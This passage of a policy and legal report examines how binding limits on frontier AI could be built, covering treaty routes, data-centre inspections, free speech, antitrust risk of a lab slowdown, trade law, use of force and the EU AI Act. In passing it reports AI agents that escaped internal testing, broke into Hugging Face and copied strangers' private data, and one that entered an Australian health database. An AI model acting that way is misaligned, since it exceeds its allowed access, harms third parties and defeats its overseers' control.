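|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
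| International network of AI testing institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process on AI | States with shared values | −1.5 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 4 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no established global institution combines open membership with an agenda centred on development. That is plausible, though it partly reflects how they chose and scored the cases. They scored China's organisation from a founding statement and some of its rivals from negotiated legal texts, in which parties tend to promise less. Also, four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

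In June 2026 the organisation had a name, a host city and a purpose, but no official list of members and no announced funding or voting rules. If it keeps its open membership and its emphasis on sovereignty, its members will probably want to decide by consensus, which has stalled talks in Geneva. It seems better suited to sharing the benefits of AI than to enforcing limits. Still, it would give many developing countries a place to discuss AI with China, which the network of testing institutes does not.

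Guey and colleagues cite work by Cihon and others which found that separate institutions can experiment and adapt, although fragmentation causes real problems. For a control regime, the most serious problem would be two incompatible sets of tests, because a developer that failed one could advertise that it had passed the other.

### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. In September 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later he warned there about dialogue drifting towards such control. President Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly.

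After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel can be valuable. Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, American and Soviet naval officers met every year to discuss dangerous encounters, even during some of the worst years of the Cold War. But a channel works only if both sides respond, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, since neither will want to report every failed test.

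Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, in the same week as the Geneva conference. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

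In November 2024, by contrast, both governments' published accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was not binding either.

Without an agreed text, states have no common definition of human involvement. Media reports cited by the Guardian put the US military's goal at 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. The United States could call that human control, and China would have no agreed definition to cite in objecting.

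Even so, an agreement between the two powers is the most likely route to binding rules, as the experts in the CFR survey also thought. Only two governments have to agree, and their countries have most of the world's AI computing power.

Other countries have good reasons to object to an agreement between only the United States and China. AI agents can harm them too, as Australia discovered when one got into a government health database, and a private line between the two powers would not have warned Australia. The two powers might also choose limits that protect their own lead. India has always refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and denies them to everyone else, and India later built its own. A country that considered an AI agreement equally unfair could host data centres for developers who wanted to avoid it.

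These objections are a strong argument against a permanent two-power arrangement but a weaker one against starting with two powers. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wrote the 1963 partial nuclear test ban by themselves, then opened it to all countries, and more than 100 signed within months. France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Similar holdouts would do more damage to a limit on AI, because one country could release a dangerous model worldwide. The two powers would therefore need to offer other countries incentives to join, such as access to incident warnings and a vote on how inspections work in their own territory.

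## What existing law permits and forbids

A treaty between the United States and China would bind their governments, not companies. But private laboratories build almost all of the most powerful models (Baker 2024, *International law and advanced AI*). A binding regime therefore has to regulate them through each country's domestic law or, less commonly, through treaty duties that apply directly to companies. Even then, governments would do most of the enforcing.

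### How a promise becomes law at home

An American president can make an international promise in four main ways.

| Route | Who has to approve | Example | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Chemical Weapons Convention | In practice, by giving notice |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house | 1972 interim limits on nuclear missiles | By giving notice, though any related laws stay in force |
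| Executive agreement | The president alone | Paris climate agreement | By giving notice, as President Trump has done twice |
| Political commitment | The president alone | 2015 Iran nuclear deal | At once |

If all 100 US senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, with 28 conditions attached. Two years later the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so an AI treaty would need support from both.

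The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 limits the quicker routes. It bars the US government from accepting militarily significant limits on its forces or armaments without a treaty or a new law. Nobody has tested whether a frontier model is an armament. Acting alone, a president could probably set up a channel for AI incidents, but the authority to accept a cap on military training runs would be much more doubtful.

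A treaty may not be enforceable against a company even after the Senate approves it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, even if the president orders compliance. A treaty limiting compute would almost certainly need such a law to define the offence and the penalty. Congress passed the law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, 18 months after the Senate vote, and inspectors first visited American chemical plants in 2000. Estimates of how long an AI treaty would take should include time for this extra step.

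The implementing law is also harder to undo than the treaty. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate, but no president can repeal a statute. Limits on AI would therefore last longest if Congress wrote them into law, however the president had agreed to them, though an administration that opposed them could still enforce them weakly.

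In the EU, the member states' governments conclude most international agreements by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. The European Parliament usually has to consent. The agreement then binds both the EU and its members. But national security remains each member's responsibility, so an agreement covering military AI would probably also need ratification by every member state.

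China's formal process is easier. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on important treaties, and it is very unlikely to reject one that the Communist Party leadership wants. China could therefore ratify a treaty and pass the necessary regulations quickly. But China has no independent court that could force the government to comply, which makes outside inspection more important.

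### Searching private data centres

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. The Supreme Court lets inspectors enter without a warrant only in closely regulated industries, and in 2015 it counted four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car junkyard. Congress could try to add data centres to the list, but doing so would invite a lawsuit.

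The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act avoids the problem by requiring a warrant when the owner of a plant does not consent to an inspection. For a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant. They do not have to show evidence of wrongdoing, only that the convention covers the plant and that they chose it by neutral criteria. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a breach, officials need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause.

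Routine visits to declared data centres could work in the same way, and few judges would refuse a warrant for a site on an agreed list. American law would make inspection hardest at hidden sites, which a cheat is most likely to use. The best evidence of a hidden site may be a satellite image or an intercepted message that an intelligence agency does not want to show a judge, and a foreign government's suspicion may not amount to probable cause. A halt would make inspection harder still, because a cluster of a few dozen chips could sit in a private home, where constitutional protection is strongest.

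The Act also protects companies' secrets. It bars staff of the environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying the inspectors, so those agencies cannot use a visit to look for unrelated violations. It lets owners sue the US government if they lose trade secrets because of an inspection. One of the Senate's conditions forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad.

For AI, the equivalent of a sample is a copy of the weights. If Congress applied the same condition to weights, the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could not hold American models unless it were in the United States. China would presumably make the same demand, so each country might need its own data centre.

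Compensation could be expensive. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may have to pay if it reveals them. But a company that hands over data when the law already allows disclosure has a much weaker claim. A licensing law should therefore state in advance what regulators may share with inspectors.

The Act lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention itself gives governments no such right. Copying this clause for a treaty on frontier AI would be dangerous, because nearly every important site would qualify for refusal and China could pass the same clause.

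### Free speech

The First Amendment limits what American governments can forbid people to publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court also accepted that officials may consider what the code does when it runs. The case for protecting model weights is weaker, since no human can read billions of numbers as an argument, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on them.

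The strength of a free-speech challenge depends on the rule. A requirement to guard weights against theft restricts little speech. Requiring a licence to release a model is legally riskier, because courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, though the government could argue that it is regulating a working tool rather than speech. Mandatory reports raise a different problem because they compel companies to speak. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech. Reports on cybersecurity tests are more factual and should be easier to defend.

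MIRI's proposed ban on publishing certain research would be the hardest to uphold. In the closest precedent, from 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

A current case shows how slowly courts may settle such questions. Minnesota banned AI tools that undress people in pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the ban restricts speech because of its content. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The ruling offers little guidance on whether controls on frontier models would survive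 a court challenge.

### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price-fixing between rivals, as automatically illegal and judge others by their effects on competition. A company may slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did this year, but it runs a legal risk if it agrees with rivals to do so.

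On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably in public the same day. Six days later, four customers sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money, and they seek to represent paying users nationwide.

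*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising an idea on the same day may not be enough.

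Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and said that such arguments belong in Congress. Laboratories that agreed to train fewer models for safety reasons would be making a similar argument.

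For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, such as a Justice Department letter telling companies whether it would challenge their plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby, but the answers it published were mostly not what the AI companies wanted.

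Officials have been equally skeptical of an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, who has sponsored a licensing bill, also ruled out an exemption.

Compulsory limits therefore carry less antitrust risk than voluntary ones. If Congress orders every developer to stop at a threshold, the companies that stop are obeying a law, and they may lobby for that law together. Sharing incident reports is also much safer than agreeing on the pace of development, provided companies leave out prices and product plans.

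### Trade rules and their security exception

Chip controls and import bans have to comply with the WTO's rules. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade forbids most limits on the quantity of exports and requires members to treat each other equally. China challenged the American chip controls under these rules in December 2022.

The United States can invoke Article XXI, which allows a country to take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain situations, such as an "emergency in international relations" or the supply of a military. The US government maintains that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed, ruling in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that an emergency has to exist in fact and that the measure must be plausibly connected to it.

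Controls on sales to a military rival could probably pass that test. Controls on sales to Malaysia or Brazil, meant to stop chips from being passed on, would be harder to justify. But a country that lost a WTO case would face limited consequences, because it could appeal to the WTO's defunct appeals body and leave the case unresolved.

The best precedent for the import bans in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme is a US ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body ruled against the ban because the United States had applied it unfairly, but in 2001 it accepted a revised version that gave countries more flexibility. A ban on uncertified AI would have a fair chance of surviving a WTO challenge if any country could qualify and regulators accepted different ways of reaching the same level of safety.

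### Force against outsiders

A treaty cannot bind a country that has not joined it, so such a country does not violate the treaty by training a model that the treaty forbids, however dangerous the model is. Members may still refuse to sell the country chips, within the limits of trade law, but the training alone does not entitle them to attack it.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force between states. The Charter's two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. A training run that might produce an uncontrollable AI in six months is not an armed attack, and its builders may intend no harm. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

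The "protective actions" in MIRI's draft would therefore be unlawful against states outside the treaty in most cases, unless the Security Council approved them. A treaty clause authorizing them would not change this, because the UN Charter prevails over other agreements. If the United States and China both wanted a strike, the Council might approve it, but Russia, Britain or France could still veto it.

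Deterrence by sabotage has the same weakness, though the law on cyberattacks is less clear. Many governments accept that a cyberattack counts as force if it does the kind of damage a bomb would. Secretly corrupting a training run might not meet that standard but could still violate the other state's sovereignty. States have carried out such operations before without facing a court, so the law mostly makes sabotage harder to admit, which is a problem for a strategy that depends on open threats.

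### Washington against the states

The only American laws that specifically bind frontier developers today are state laws, and the federal government has tried to override them. Congress can override state laws because the Constitution puts federal law above them, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The department has since backed xAI in the Minnesota case (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). One argument against state AI laws is that they burden trade between states, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 by upholding California's rules on pork from pigs raised elsewhere.

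Congress has continued to consider overriding state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September combined an override of state laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The three main bills of early December would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues.

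Companies reasonably complain that 50 sets of rules are costly to follow. But overriding state laws before a federal regime is working would leave frontier developers with fewer legal duties than they have now. If Congress wants one national rule, it could end the state laws on the day the federal duties take effect. An AI treaty would need no separate override, since a treaty and the law implementing it already take precedence over state law.

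### Whether the EU AI Act covers escaped agents

The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into use. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research before release. OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so it has a serious argument that the Act did not apply.

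The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market, so its reach over unreleased models is hard to interpret.

Two passages in the Act help the Commission. The first says that the research exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This is not decisive, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and the agents were supposed to stay inside one. The second passage, in the Act's introductory recitals, seems more useful. It suggests that the rules do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not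 essential to its products and do not affect people's rights. An agent that copies strangers' private data arguably fails that test. However, recitals only guide interpretation and do not create duties.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that this duty may not cover future incidents. Models already on the European market would be easier to cover because the company selling them must manage their risks throughout their lifecycle.

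These arguments may soon be tested for the first time. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the Office is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies.

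If the Commission loses in court, lawmakers will have to amend the Act for it to cover the stage of development at which the agents escaped. An amendment could keep the exemption for ordinary research but withdraw it for any model that exceeds the compute threshold and can run code or access a network.

### What governments can do without new laws

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the Institute for Law & AI, reviews the powers a US president already has. It concludes that a full system for licensing chips, training and release would almost certainly need new legislation, but that several older laws could authorize parts of it.

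The most versatile law is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Act to make developers report large training runs and safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Title I lets the president direct scarce materials to chosen firms, so in theory officials could reserve chips for developers that meet safety conditions. The institute considers this unlikely and more aggressive than any precedent. Both powers were due to expire in September 2025 and depend on Congress to renew them.

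Section 708, which has no expiry date, gives companies a defence against antitrust suits for anything they do under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved for national defence. The institute thinks such an agreement could pause larger training runs or set their pace. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the FTC, must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It could do the same for AI laboratories within months, but Trump has dismissed calls to limit AI. His administration has also called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

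Export law already supports the chip controls and can cover model weights that a company keeps secret. It generally does not reach software that anyone may download, so it cannot stop a developer from publishing open weights. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include one that advertises a safety promise and then breaks it. That would give voluntary pledges some legal force, but only against false claims, and a company could avoid the risk by promising less.

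The government can also use its influence as a customer and a source of classified information. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports on a lawsuit seeking records of what the plaintiff calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. Informal review can start immediately, but outsiders cannot check it and the next president can end it. If officials tried to use a 1950s law to block a release, a court might well decide that Congress never gave them so large a power.

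### The Council of Europe convention

One binding treaty on AI exists, but it has not entered into force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join.

The convention requires its members to make sure AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, assess and reduce risks, and set up effective oversight. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention sets no compute threshold and creates no inspectors. Members report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation.

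The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. They must apply its principles to public bodies but may choose other measures for private companies. The EU has declared that it will cover companies through the AI Act, while Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly.

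The research exemption is narrower than the EU's because it does not apply when testing has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Tests in which agents might break into other organisations' systems and copy personal data would plausibly meet that description, whether or not anyone planned to sell the model. The EU could borrow this wording for its Act.

By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, including the United States, the UK, Japan and Canada but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three that are. If they did so on 15 January 2027,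 the convention would enter into force on 1 May. The United States signed under the Biden administration and could join only by one of the routes above.
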